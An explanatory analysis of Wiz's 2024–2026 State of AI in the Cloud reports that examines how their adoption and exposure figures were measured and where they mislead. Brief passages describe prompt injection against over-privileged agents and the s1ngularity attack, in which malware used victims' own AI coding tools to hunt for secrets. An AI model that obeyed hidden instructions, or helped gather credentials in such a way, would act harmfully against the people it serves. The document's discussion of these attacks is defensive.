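# Wiz's "State of AI in the Cloud" reports, 2024 to 2026: what they measured and how to use the figures

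## What the reports are and how Wiz counts AI

*State of AI in the Cloud* is a series of reports in which Wiz, a cloud security company, estimates how many organizations have artificial intelligence (AI) in their cloud accounts. A cloud account is one billing and administrative unit with a provider that rents out computers, storage and software, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A large organization may have hundreds. Wiz has published three editions, in January 2024, February 2025 and April 2026. Each leads with percentages, such as the 2026 edition's figure that 81% of organizations use a cloud provider's AI services. The figures come from telemetry, data that software collects automatically from customers' systems, rather than from a survey.

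Wiz's main product searches a customer's cloud accounts for weaknesses attackers could use, such as outdated programs, storage open to the public or passwords left in files. The company also sells AI security posture management (AI-SPM), which lists a customer's AI systems and checks their settings. Google agreed to buy Wiz in March 2025 and completed the purchase on March 11, 2026 (Google, 2026). The 2026 edition appeared seven weeks later, when Wiz belonged to a company that sells one of the services the report counts. Wiz keeps its brand and still works on rival clouds. The 2024 edition ranked cloud providers by AI use, with Microsoft first. The 2026 edition has no such ranking, so the change of owner matters less than it might have.

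### The three editions

The first edition came out on January 17, 2024, the same date as SiliconANGLE's news story *As generative AI takes over the cloud* (2024). Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2024* (2024) lists a sample of over 150,000 cloud accounts and data from throughout 2023, but on its blog Wiz (2024) wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of accounts.

The second edition had the same mismatch a year later. It was out by February 28, 2025, when Waters (2025) summarized it in *85% of Organizations Are Using Some Form of AI*. The main web page, Wiz's *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025* (2025), gives the number of accounts as "hundreds of thousands", while the blog post, Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025), gives it as "over 150,000". The two need not conflict, since any number above 200,000 would fit both phrases, but "over 150,000" would be an odd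 description of, say, 400,000 accounts. Perhaps someone carried the phrase over from the year before. Neither page gives a collection period. The best clue is a chart from the report, labeled January 2025, in Virtualization Review's *DeepSeek Debut Drives Increase in Self-Hosted Models, Says Cloud AI Report* (2025).

SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) dates the third edition to April 29, 2026. The methodology note in Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) describes a sample of hundreds of thousands of "cloud environments" throughout 2025, although the report's trend chart labels its last point "Early 2026". The change of unit is misleading, because the note probably means accounts. A cloud environment normally means everything one organization runs in the cloud, and Wiz uses the term that way in its results, where 81% of environments on one page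 becomes 81% of organizations on the next. By that definition, the sample would contain hundreds of thousands of organizations, which seems far too many for a company whose named customers are large firms such as Shell, BMW and Morgan Stanley.

Wiz's numbering is also an unreliable way to tell the editions apart. Wiz correctly called the 2025 edition its "second annual" report, but used the same label on the web page for *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026).

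### How a scan works

Yan and Modi describe the process for Google's cloud in *Identify and prioritize security risks with Wiz Security Graph and Google Cloud*. The customer gives Wiz read-only permission. Wiz queries the provider's APIs, the interfaces programs use to look up what the cloud contains, and builds a list of every service in use and its settings. This is enough to find an AI service that the provider runs, because the provider's own records list it.

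Wiz detects software on the customer's machines in a second step. The scanner copies the startup disk of each virtual machine, records the packages and applications on the copy, and then deletes it. This step also finds AI libraries and model files. Wiz's *Agentless Scanning Best Practices* calls the method "agentless" because the customer installs nothing on the machines. According to an older Wiz post on the scanner, only metadata and results are sent back to Wiz, with sensitive details removed. Wiz therefore knows that a certain machine has a model on it, but does not hold the data the model works on.

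A single customer receives the results as an inventory. Wiz's *AI Security Assessment Sample Report*, for example, lists 18 managed and 15 hosted AI technologies, and a virtual machine holding two models whose files could run unwanted code.

### What Wiz counts

A *managed AI service* is AI that a cloud provider runs and rents out. The main examples in the 2024 edition are Amazon SageMaker, Azure AI Services and Google's Vertex AI. The category covers more than chatbots and image generators. Azure AI Services, for example, includes Text Analytics and Bing Custom Search. For AWS, Wiz's 2024 comparison of providers counted SageMaker notebooks and domains, which are workspaces for data scientists. It left out Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting generative models, because Amazon had opened it to all customers only in September 2023.

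*Self-hosted AI software* means AI libraries and tools that an organization installs on its own cloud machines, whether or not a model is there too. Examples are Hugging Face Transformers, a library for running language models, and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications around them. A *self-hosted AI model* is a trained model that the organization stores and runs on those machines. The most common type that Wiz could identify in 2024 was BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. Wiz calls models *transitive* when they come inside other companies' software without anyone choosing to deploy them.

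An *SDK* (software development kit) is a code library that a program uses to call a service such as OpenAI's, while the model itself runs on OpenAI's or Microsoft's computers. Wiz reports the share of organizations with OpenAI's SDKs separately, but it also seems to count SDKs as self-hosted software. It describes the same 69% of environments as having "self-hosted AI and ML software" in the 2024 report and "self-hosted AI SDKs and tools" in the blog post. If SDKs do count, an organization can be counted as running self-hosted AI software even when every model it uses runs on OpenAI's computers.

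The 2026 edition adds newer technologies, including AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and other software, and MCP servers, which connect AI systems to tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It also adds AI coding assistants and the extensions that add AI to code editors. It is unclear how Wiz finds the extensions, since programmers often write code on laptops, outside any cloud account. Wiz's *Seeing AI Clearly* lists several sources of evidence besides cloud scans, including code repositories, logs of calls to models, and network traffic. The methodology note mentions only "infrastructure and configuration signals", so nobody outside the company can tell which of these sources the figures are based on.

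### From detections to a percentage

Wiz publishes no formula, but its wording ("at least one AI coding assistant present") implies a simple one. The scanner detects a resource, library or model file in some account. Wiz attributes the account to an organization. If any of the organization's accounts contains a detection of the relevant kind, the organization counts as 1, and otherwise as 0. Then:

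share of adopters = organizations with at least one detection ÷ all organizations in the sample

Two invented organizations show how counting by organization differs from counting by account. Halden Foods has three cloud accounts, and in one of them an analyst opened a SageMaker notebook in 2023 to follow a tutorial, then forgot about it. Corvane Insurance has 300 accounts, and in 40 of them Azure OpenAI models process customers' claims all day. Both count as using managed AI services, so the share of organizations is 100%, but the share of accounts is 41 out of 303, or about 14%. Wiz gives its sample size in accounts ("over 150,000") but most of its results as shares of organizations, so readers can tell very little about how many organizations a percentage is based on.

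### What the method catches and what it misses

Halden's head of technology, asked in a survey whether the company uses AI in the cloud, would answer no in good faith. The scan is more reliable here because it does not depend on anyone's memory and it covers old test machines that nobody has labelled. Wiz's 2025 survey of security readiness suggests that the problem is common, since 87% of respondents said they used AI services but 25% could not see which ones were running. Transitive models are even harder to report in a questionnaire. Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2026) says that some organizations may be running self-hosted AI without fully realizing it.

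A detection shows almost nothing about how much anyone uses the detected software or service. Disk scans show installed software, not running processes, so a library that no program has called for two years looks the same as one in constant use. In the 2024 edition, Wiz tried to estimate the amount of use by counting instances, the separate copies of a service that an organization has set up, and took fewer than ten as a sign of experimentation. But it conceded that it did not know how many instances served experiments and how many served production, and that it was assuming more instances meant more use. That assumption seems doubtful, since a single Azure OpenAI instance can serve a whole company.

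For similar reasons, the scans can't show what an organization uses AI for. *Seeing AI Clearly* acknowledges that scanning a cloud identifies resources but doesn't show how models, agents and tools fit together into an application. A fraud detector and an abandoned demo may therefore look the same in a scan.

Wiz's inventory does not cover browser-based tools or experiments on people's own computers, according to its *AI Inventory*. A firm whose 5,000 employees use ChatGPT in a browser every day, but that has no AI in its cloud accounts, counts as having no AI. Customers can also exclude services from the scan.

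### Who is in the sample

Wiz cautions that its 2026 adoption figures should be read as "lower-bound estimates, not as a measure of global organizational adoption". They are lower bounds because a scan can easily miss AI but will seldom detect AI that isn't there, so the true share among the scanned organizations is probably at or above the published one. This applies only to the presence of AI. As an estimate of regular use, the published figure may well be too high, because it also counts organizations like Halden, which have AI but don't use it regularly.

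The bound also doesn't apply to firms in general. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 edition states outright that the accounts belong to Wiz's customers, but a scan needs permissions that only a customer would grant. The share for all firms is the average of the shares for customers and other firms, weighted by the number of firms in each group. Suppose that Wiz's customers are 1% of all firms, that 81% of them have managed AI services, and that 30% of other firms do. The overall share would be 0.01 × 81% + 0.99 × 30%, or about 30.5%. The 1% and the 30% are made up, but they show that even if the 81% is accurate for customers, it isn't a minimum for all firms.

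Wiz's customers are likely to score higher on AI adoption than other firms. A company that pays for cloud security usually has a lot in the cloud to protect. Google said that half of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, were Wiz customers, and nearly six months after the purchase closed Wiz wrote that leading AI laboratories were too. Size alone also raises an organization's chance of being counted as an adopter, because a single detection is enough. If each account had a 1% chance of containing a managed AI service, independently of the rest, an organization with five accounts would have about a 5% chance of being counted. An organization with 200 accounts, as many as Wiz's customer Bridgewater connected, would have an 87% chance.

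Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports a much lower figure than Wiz's 81%. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined a sample of thousands of organizations among its own customers and found that just over one in five used cloud-hosted AI inference services, such as Amazon Bedrock, in September 2026. Part of the gap must come from definitions, because Datadog counted services that run models on request, a narrower group than Wiz's managed services, at least as Wiz described those in 2024. The two companies don't publish enough to show how much of the gap comes from differences between their customers. Datadog does at least name the products whose customers supplied the data, and it prints the log queries behind some of its other findings.

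Wiz's 2026 methodology note is four short paragraphs long. It does not give the number of organizations, or their mix by size, country or industry beyond "a wide range of industries". Without the mix, an outside analyst cannot reweight the sample to resemble firms in general. The note also does not list the technologies that count as AI, or specify whether an organization that connects only some of its accounts is counted like any other.

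## How to read the adoption figures and compare them across years

Wiz's adoption figures, as shares of all organizations in each edition's sample, are as follows.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Changes of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed AI services | 70% | 74% | 81% | Also "managed AI models" in 2026 |
| Self-hosted AI software | 69% | 77% | 90% | "Dedicated AI/ML software" in 2025 |
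| Self-hosted AI models | 42% | 75% | 63% | None |
| OpenAI or Azure OpenAI SDKs | 53% | 67% or 63% | No figure | None |

The figures for managed services are the easiest to compare, because Wiz gives the previous year's figure with each new one: 74% in 2025, "up from 70%", and 81% in 2026, up from 74%. The increase grew from 4 to 7 percentage points, so it is odd that Virtualization Review described managed services as having "stabilized" in the 2025 edition and that Wiz used the same word for AI adoption in 2026. Some of the latest rise may come from timing. If Wiz counted everything it saw during 2025, the 2026 figure would include an organization that opened a service in March and closed it in May, whereas a snapshot taken in January 2025 would miss one that did the same in 2024.

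Datadog also found growth in its narrower category, services that run models on request. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of organizations using them rose from 13% to 21% on AWS, from 11% to 16% on Azure and from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud.

The figures for self-hosted software are harder to compare across years. The word "dedicated" in the 2025 label suggests a narrower category, perhaps one that excludes general-purpose packages with some AI, but Wiz published no definition. If the category was narrower that year, the rise from 69% to 77% understates the growth in adoption, and the rise from 77% to 90% overstates it.

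For SDKs, Wiz gave 67% on the 2025 edition's web page and 63% in its blog post. One figure may be a typo, or the two may come from different dates. Both are at least 10 percentage points above the earlier 53%. The safest way to cite the share is "63% to 67%".

The 2025 edition also gives a combined figure of 85% for organizations that had AI of some kind. Orca Security, a competitor of Wiz, reported a similar figure, 84%, for AI use in the cloud, according to Security Magazine's *84% of Organizations Are Now Using AI in the Cloud* (2025). There is no combined figure for 2026, but the share must be at least 90%, since that many organizations had self-hosted AI software.

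### Finding the base

Many of Wiz's other percentages are shares of a smaller group, such as Azure customers or organizations that self-host models. To turn one into a share of all organizations, multiply:

share of all organizations = share of the group × the group's share of all organizations

The 2024 comparison of cloud providers shows how much an adoption figure depends on its base. Wiz reported adoption for each provider as a share of that provider's customers and as a share of all organizations. Dividing the second share by the first gives the share of organizations that used that provider.

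| Service | Share of the provider's customers | Share of all organizations | Implied share using the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Services | 70% | 39% | 56% |
| Amazon SageMaker notebooks or domains | 53% | 44% | 83% |
| Google Vertex AI or AI Platform | 44% | 15% | 34% |

The last column adds up to 173% because many organizations use several providers. The total also confirms that an "environment" here means an organization, because each account belongs to only one provider and shares of accounts could not add up to more than 100%.

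Microsoft "leads the pack", as Wiz concluded, only when each provider's share is calculated among its own customers. Among all organizations, Amazon led by 44% to 39% because far more of them used AWS. In its blog post, Wiz nevertheless ranked Microsoft first in "total AI deployment" and cited the 39%. The comparison also favored Microsoft because it counted a whole family of Azure services but only two kinds of SageMaker resource. Wiz left out Amazon Bedrock, which it had detected in at least 15% of organizations. Including Bedrock would put Amazon's share between 44% and 59%, depending on how many Bedrock users also had SageMaker.

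The same multiplication lowers the 2025 edition's most prominent figure. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that released R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. Wiz found DeepSeek's models at 7% of the organizations that self-hosted any model. Since 75% of organizations self-hosted a model, DeepSeek's share of all organizations was 0.07 × 75%, or about 5%. Wiz's blog post gave the figure as "7% of organizations", without the base. It also reported that adoption had tripled in under two weeks, which would mean a rise from a little under 2% of all organizations to about 5%. The 130,000 downloads Wiz mentioned are a different kind of evidence, because anyone in the world could have downloaded the models from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models.

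In 2026 Wiz reported the prevalence of transitive models, the ones that arrive inside other companies' software. Among organizations with self-hosted models, 68% had at least some transitive models and 18% had nothing else. As shares of all organizations, these are 0.68 × 63%, or about 43%, and 0.18 × 63%, or about 11%. The 63% therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

- 20% of all organizations had only models that they had deployed themselves.
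- 32% had both kinds.
- 11% had only transitive models.

Wiz puts "at least" before the 18%, but the true share could be lower, because if the scanner misses a model that an organization deployed on purpose, Wiz may wrongly count that organization in the transitive-only group.

### BERT and the meaning of "self-hosted model"

BERT, the model type that Wiz identified most often, turns a passage of text into numbers that represent its meaning. Programmers use it to sort customer complaints by subject, pick out names in contracts or match a search query to relevant documents. Unlike the models behind ChatGPT, it isn't designed to hold a conversation or write long answers. The standard version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. BERT can run on an ordinary server, and a software company can easily add it to a product to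 improve search.

In the 2024 edition, 49% of organizations with self-hosted models had BERT, or about 20% of all organizations. The 2025 web page describes BERT as "rising from 49% to 74%" but doesn't specify what the 74% is a share of. If the comparison is sound, it must also be a share of organizations with self-hosted models. Those made up 75% of all organizations in 2025, so about 56% of all organizations would have had BERT (0.74 × 75%).

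The increase in BERT is large enough to account for the entire rise in self-hosting that year. The share of organizations with BERT rose from about 20% to 56%, while the share with self-hosted models but no detected BERT fell from about 22% (42% minus 20%) to about 19% (75% minus 56%). DeepSeek, found in 5% of all organizations, can't have contributed much. Wiz's blog post presented the surge as companies seeking to customize AI and keep control of their data. Some companies surely had those aims, but BERT is a small model from 2018, and its appearance in many more places looks more like the result of vendors including it in their software, or of the scanner getting better at recognizing it. The post attributed the surge "in large part" to "third-party models", which could mean models bundled with other software or just models made by another company.

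Some of the 74% that had BERT may also have had other models. An organization may run BERT in its search engine and a large chat model elsewhere, and Wiz would count it under both. Mistral AI, a French developer of chat models, entered the ten most common model families in 2025, and Wiz named Alibaba's Qwen2 as a newcomer, but Wiz's web page gives no percentages for either. The 75% doesn't measure how many organizations host their own chatbot-style model, since a single copy of BERT is enough for an organization to be counted.

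### The fall from 75% to 63%

In the 2026 edition, Wiz wrote that "self-hosted AI continues to expand" and, in the next sentence, that at least 63% of organizations had self-hosted models. It did not mention that this was down 12 points from 75% in the previous edition. Its 2026 blog post omits the 63%. Its web page for the edition mistakenly gives the 90% figure for self-hosted software as the figure for self-hosted "models", so a reader comparing it with the previous 75% would see a rise of 15 points.

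Wiz may have revised its early 2025 figure of 75% for self-hosted models. The 2026 edition charts all three main categories from early 2024 to early 2026, but the chart has percentages only on its axis. If the line for self-hosted models is well below 75% at early 2025, Wiz recalculated that year's figure. The text can't confirm this because it repeats the 2025 figure for managed services but not for self-hosted models.

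The gap between self-hosted software and self-hosted models suggests that 2025 is the odd year. Software was 27 points more common than models in both 2024 (69% against 42%) and 2026 (90% against 63%), but only two points more common in 2025 (77% against 75%). Wiz may have counted models more generously that year, or software more strictly, which would fit its use of the word "dedicated". This evidence is circumstantial, and several explanations are possible.

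Wiz may have tightened its rules for detecting model files in 2026, for example to ignore tiny test models that come with software libraries. BERT accounted for so much of the 2025 figure that a change in how the scanner recognizes it could move the total by many points.

Wiz may have narrowed its definition by no longer counting some bundled models. It can't have excluded all of them, because organizations that have only bundled models account for 11 of the 63 percentage points.

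A change in the sample could explain some of the drop from 75% to 63%, since new customers may differ from old ones. If a third of the organizations in the 2026 sample were new and the share among the rest stayed at 75%, the share among the new ones would have to be only 39% to bring the total down to 63%. But self-hosted software rose by 13 points in the same sample, so the new organizations would need to have plenty of AI software and few models. That is possible but seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

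The decline may be real. Organizations may have deleted models or moved to managed services. Software vendors could also cause a decline without their customers deciding anything. If a widely used product stopped including BERT, every organization whose only model came with that product would drop out of the count when it next updated the product.

Wiz's claim of expansion could still be true if both figures are minimums and the scanner missed more models in 2026 than before, but then the published percentages are not evidence for it. Until Wiz explains the change, the three figures should not be treated as a trend. Skipping 2025 and citing growth from 42% to 63% is only a little safer, because if the definition changed in 2026, those two figures would not be comparable either.

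### How much AI organizations use

The 2024 edition grouped organizations by how many instances of managed AI services they had. About 32% had fewer than ten, 28% had more, and "another 10%" had 50 or more. These add up to the 70% that used managed services, so they are shares of all organizations, and the 28% must mean 10 to 49 instances. Altogether, 38% had ten or more. Among users of managed services, 46% (32 ÷ 70) had fewer than ten, and Wiz described this group as probably still experimenting.

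The number of instances may not reflect how much a company uses AI, and Wiz's own explanation for the low numbers further weakens the "experimenter" label. Some cloud providers were limiting how many instances a customer could create, and training could cost as much as $100 an hour. A company using its full quota all day could therefore have looked like an experimenter.

The 2024 edition's most dramatic number, the 228% growth of Azure OpenAI between June and October 2023, is also based on instances. It means there were 3.28 times as many instances, not necessarily 3.28 times as many organizations using the service. For example, a company with 40 Azure OpenAI instances that added 91 more would increase its total by 228%, even though no new organization had adopted the service. New Wiz customers could also have inflated the total, but probably not by much, because they would have brought other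 Azure AI services with them, and those grew by only 13% on average. Google's Vertex AI grew by 45% over the same months. Demand for Azure OpenAI clearly jumped, but Wiz didn't publish how many organizations accounted for the increase.

The main 2026 figure on depth of adoption is that 42% of organizations "depend on a single AI model", but it is unclear which organizations this percentage is based on. One sentence refers to organizations that use managed models, which would make the share of all organizations about 34% (42% of 81%). The caption refers to organizations in general.

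The accompanying chart has a more serious problem. Its horizontal axis shows the number of managed models as "≥x", meaning x or more. Read literally, the value at 1 is the share of cloud environments with *one or more* managed models. If 81% of environments use managed models, that value should be 81%, but the vertical axis stops at 50%. A value of 42% would fit, so Wiz may have taken the share with at least one identifiable model and described it as the share with exactly one.

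The difference matters because Wiz also reports that 21% of organizations have ten or more managed models. If 42% have at least one, half of those have ten or more, and Wiz's conclusion that organizations are consolidating around a few models loses most of its support. But Wiz also writes that "most" users have fewer than ten, which doesn't quite fit this reading because half is not a majority. The chart might instead group organizations into ranges, with 42% having one to four models. The 42% figure is too uncertain to cite as evidence of dependence on one supplier. Even if it is right, an organization with one managed model may also have several self-hosted ones.

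In the 2026 edition, a less prominent figure comes closest to measuring use, because it concerns what the models are for. At least 40% of organizations, or about half of those that have managed models, deploy them to support agents or automated workflows. Wiz doesn't explain how it identifies these deployments.

### Coding tools, agents and MCP servers

Four figures in the 2026 edition have no counterpart in the earlier ones:

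- At least 80% of organizations have AI extensions for code editors.
- At least 71% have an AI coding assistant.
- At least 57% have self-hosted AI agent technologies.
- At least 80% have MCP servers.

The two figures for coding tools overlap. By Wiz's definitions, an assistant responds to a programmer's prompts one step at a time, while a coding agent plans and carries out longer tasks with little help. Both can run as extensions, so an organization with GitHub Copilot in its editors could count toward both the 80% and the 71%. Wiz also applies these definitions inconsistently. Its examples of assistants include Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which can plan and carry out multi-step work and fit its definition of an agent better.

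One detection is enough to count an organization, and Wiz notes that programmers usually adopt assistants on their own initiative, so many of the organizations in the 71% may have only a few people using them. Wiz also quotes GitHub's finding that 80% of new developers try an AI assistant in their first week on its platform. Wiz's figure for extensions is also 80%, but it is a share of organizations rather than of people who join GitHub.

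Wiz describes agent technologies as a category "largely absent from production environments a year ago". The earlier editions don't show whether this is true, because they didn't have that category. In 2024, though, Wiz found LangChain in 32% of environments, and Datadog classes LangChain as a framework for managing agents. If Wiz also counts LangChain as an agent technology, about a third of organizations already had one in the first edition. The 57% for agent technologies would then show substantial growth, but from a much higher starting point than Wiz implies. That figure also covers many products, among them LangGraph, OpenAI Agents and Google's ADK, and Wiz found no dominant one.

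MCP servers are new, since Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. 80% of organizations have them and 57% have self-hosted agents, so at least 23% have an MCP server but no detected agent technology. Coding assistants may explain much of that difference, because they also use MCP servers to reach files, databases and other tools. Wiz's figure on servers reachable from the internet is a share of organizations with MCP servers, not of all organizations.

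## How to tell measured exposures from examples

The security claims in the three editions draw on more varied evidence than the adoption figures do. Wiz may put a percentage from its scans next to the story of one company's mistake, and readers tend to remember the story. Readers can sort the claims by checking how Wiz obtained each one.

- A rate from customer telemetry measures how common something is among Wiz's customers. Check its base and what the scanner detected.
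- A separate Wiz study may have another sample and another method, so open it before citing the number.
- A questionnaire records what people believe about their organizations. Check how many people answered and what their jobs were.
- A single incident proves that something can happen. It can't show how often, however much data leaked.

A few claims fit none of these, because they either are another company's counts or are warnings without a number. Only two of the main claims are rates from telemetry.

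| Claim | Edition | Evidence | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of files | 2024 | Single incident | None |
| A flaw in Nvidia software affected over 35% | 2025 | Telemetry | Cloud environments |
| DeepSeek left a database open | 2025 | Single incident | None |
| Four other AI products and services had serious flaws | 2025 | Individual discoveries | None |
| 5% had internet-facing MCP servers | 2026 | Telemetry | Organizations with MCP servers |
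| One in five had unsafe AI-built applications | 2026 | Separate Wiz study | Unclear |
| 25% did not know which AI services they ran | 2026 | Questionnaire | 96 organizations |
| Thousands of Ollama model servers were public | 2026 | Another company's count | None |
| AI agents may have too many permissions | 2026 | Warning | None |

### 2024: one incident and no rate

The 2024 edition has no measured exposure rate. Wiz warned about "shadow AI", meaning AI that an organization's security team doesn't know about, but gave no figure for it. A scan alone couldn't measure it, because a scan can detect an AI service but can't show whether the security team knew about it.

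The edition's one example of harm is Microsoft's exposure of what Wiz called "38 terabytes of AI data". Microsoft researchers had posted a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that others could download image-recognition models, but the link gave access to their entire storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. The 38 terabytes were this private material, so "AI data" is inaccurate. The link also allowed changes to the files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models others were downloading. Microsoft (2023) reported that the link exposed no customer data.

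Wiz presented the case as an example of what can go wrong when companies adopt AI quickly, but the link went online in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Researchers who share huge files can easily share too much, and that risk predates the rush into generative AI.

### 2025: one rate and a list of discoveries

CVE-2024-0132 is a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use Nvidia's chips. A container packages a program and is supposed to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Using this flaw, a malicious container could take over the whole machine. Wiz's blog post for the 2025 edition described the flaw as affecting "over 35% of cloud environments".

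Wiz put that number in the headline of its original announcement but didn't explain it in the text. SecHub's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* attributes a slightly lower figure, 33%, to Wiz, based on a sample of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Trend Micro, another security company, also gives 33%. Wiz may have revised its estimate, but the difference is too small to matter much.

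More importantly, the figure is close to an adoption rate. Every version of the toolkit before the one Nvidia released on September 26, 2024 had the flaw, so nearly everyone with the toolkit counted as affected when the flaw was announced. Many machine images come with the toolkit already installed, and Wiz advised customers to start with machines where it was definitely in use. By February 2025, when the edition repeated the number, customers had had about five months to update. It is unclear how many were still at risk, especially since Trend Micro later found Nvidia's fix incomplete. A safe way to cite the figure is to say that about a third of the environments Wiz examined had the affected software in September 2024.

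The DeepSeek case is a single incident. In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, as Nolan (2025) also recounts in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. The edition covers this incident next to the growth of self-hosted DeepSeek models, but an organization that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines has no need to send its chats to DeepSeek. The incident is a reason to be careful with DeepSeek's own service, and it has little bearing on the roughly 5% of organizations that hosted the models themselves.

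Wiz also listed flaws its researchers had found in other companies' products. One in Ollama, a free program for running language models, could have let an attacker run code on the machine. Flaws in SAP AI Core, Hugging Face and Replicate, which run AI models for customers, could have given attackers access to those customers' data. SAP appears under two of the list's five headings, probably for the same discovery. Wiz's researchers chose where to look, so the length of the list doesn't indicate how common such flaws are.

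### The disputed figure on incidents

The most alarming figure attributed to the 2025 edition is unconfirmed. Virtualization Review quotes the report as saying that one in five organizations had a security incident related to their self-hosted models in January 2025, up from one in seven a year earlier, and that data leaks made up 45% of incidents. Neither Wiz's web page for the edition nor its blog post mentions these figures. The omission is strange, because a company that sells security would normally lead with such a finding.

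There are other reasons to doubt the claim. Read literally, it means that a fifth of organizations had an incident within a single month. The 2024 edition doesn't include the one-in-seven figure, and the 2026 edition doesn't update the comparison. A scan of settings and software can find a weakness, but finding an incident takes evidence that something happened, such as a record of someone copying data. Perhaps "incident" meant a warning from Wiz's product, which would make the number far less dramatic.

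Still, the magazine presents the passage as a direct quotation, and it may be accurate. Even if it is, it is unclear whether "one in five" refers to all organizations or only to those that self-hosted models. In the second case, the figure would be 15% of all organizations (20% of 75%). It is better not to use the figure until someone can point to the page and the definition.

### 2026: internet-facing servers and AI-built applications

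The 2026 edition has only one exposure rate from telemetry, which is for MCP servers. Of the organizations that have MCP servers, 5% have at least one reachable from the internet, which is about 4% of all organizations (0.05 × 80%). Wiz wrote "with 5% Internet-facing" in the executive summary, which sounds like 5% of servers rather than 5% of organizations.

A reachable server may still require a login, and a software company may make one public on purpose so that its customers' AI systems can connect to it. Wiz doesn't report how many of the servers lacked a login or what data they gave access to. The share of organizations with a detected server that a stranger could misuse is therefore probably below 5%.

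The edition also cites a study of "vibe coding", in which people describe an application in plain language and an AI system writes it. In that study, from September 2025, Wiz identified four recurring weaknesses:

- The application checked passwords in the visitor's browser, where anyone could read or bypass the check.
- Secret keys for other services were in code that every visitor downloaded.
- Database tables were open to strangers. One company's game leaked its players' personal details this way.
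- Tools meant for employees were on the public internet with no login.

These are serious mistakes, and the examples are convincing. The statistic is much weaker, because Wiz worded it in three ways. According to the study's headline, one in five organizations is "exposed to systemic risks". According to its text, one in five organizations builds on these platforms and is exposed by doing so. According to the 2026 edition, roughly one in five *of the organizations using the platforms* had affected applications. If a fifth of all organizations use the platforms and a fifth of those have a problem, then 4% of all organizations are affected, compared with 20% on a plain reading of the headline.

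The study doesn't settle the matter because it gives no number of organizations, no collection dates and no rule for when an application counts as affected. Wiz found some of the applications by searching the public internet for ones built with the popular platform Lovable. That kind of search can find affected applications, but a percentage also requires a count of the organizations whose applications were fine. The 2026 wording is the latest and most specific, so it is the one to cite, with a note that the sample is unknown. Lovable has since published security guidance and worked with Wiz on its AI's instructions, so the share may have fallen.

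### 2026: counts, warnings and cases

For public model servers, Wiz relied on Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a one-day count of 21,100 machines that appeared to run Ollama openly. Many looked like decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers, because each ran dozens of unrelated services. Excluding those left about 10,600. Censys then sent each machine two harmless questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

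The number exposed could therefore be 21,100, 10,600 or 1,500, depending on the definition. All three are counts, not shares of a total, and the owners could be companies, students or hobbyists. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a higher count than Censys' 10,600 for February 2026, but the two companies use different scanners, so the difference isn't evidence of 13% growth. Censys' decision about decoys alone changed its total by more than 10,000.

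Wiz warned that organizations using AI agents "may assign them broad privileges". An agent that has access to private data and the internet, and that reads material from untrusted sources, is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material. The danger is real, but the edition gives no figure for how common it is. Wiz could probably produce one, since its product already reads permissions in customers' accounts.

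Three of the edition's cases look different in Wiz's original accounts.

In the *s1ngularity* attack of August 2025, someone slipped malicious code into Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. The code published victims' passwords and keys. It also used AI tools already on their computers to look for sensitive files, which is why the case appears in the edition. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including over 2,000 working secrets (SecurityWeek puts the number above 2,300). The AI tools sometimes refused the task. The AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases and yielded fewer than 100 of the working secrets, so most of the damage would have happened without AI.

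*Base44* is a platform for AI-built applications. In July 2025, Wiz found that outsiders could create accounts in customers' private applications, some of which handled personnel data. The platform's owner, Wix, fixed the flaw within a day and found no sign of abuse. The 2026 edition attributes the flaw to "shared generation logic", which suggests that the AI had written the same mistake into many applications. In the original account, the fault was in the platform's own sign-up system, a familiar kind of flaw that any service with many customers could have.

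Moltbook is a social network for AI agents whose founder had AI write all the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database that anyone could read and change, with 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook's team closed the gaps within hours. The 2026 edition says the problem "was not a single coding mistake", yet the original post traced it to a single configuration setting. The Moltbook case alone doesn't show a pattern, but Wiz has some support for calling the problem one, because open databases were among the weaknesses in the vibe-coding study.

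Of these three, only s1ngularity involved a known attacker. The edition mentions other real attacks, including one in which attackers used access tokens stolen from an AI-enabled integration to take data from companies' Salesforce accounts.

### Does security lag behind adoption?

All three editions make some version of this claim. In 2026, Wiz wrote that governance was "already struggling to keep pace with adoption" and supported it with the 25% from its 2025 survey. Wiz's *AI Is Everywhere* says the survey, run with Gatepoint Research, covered 96 organizations, so 25% is 24 of them. Wiz doesn't explain in its summary how it chose them, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The respondents ranged from engineers to senior executives, and an engineer who can't list the company's AI services may have a colleague in security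 who can.

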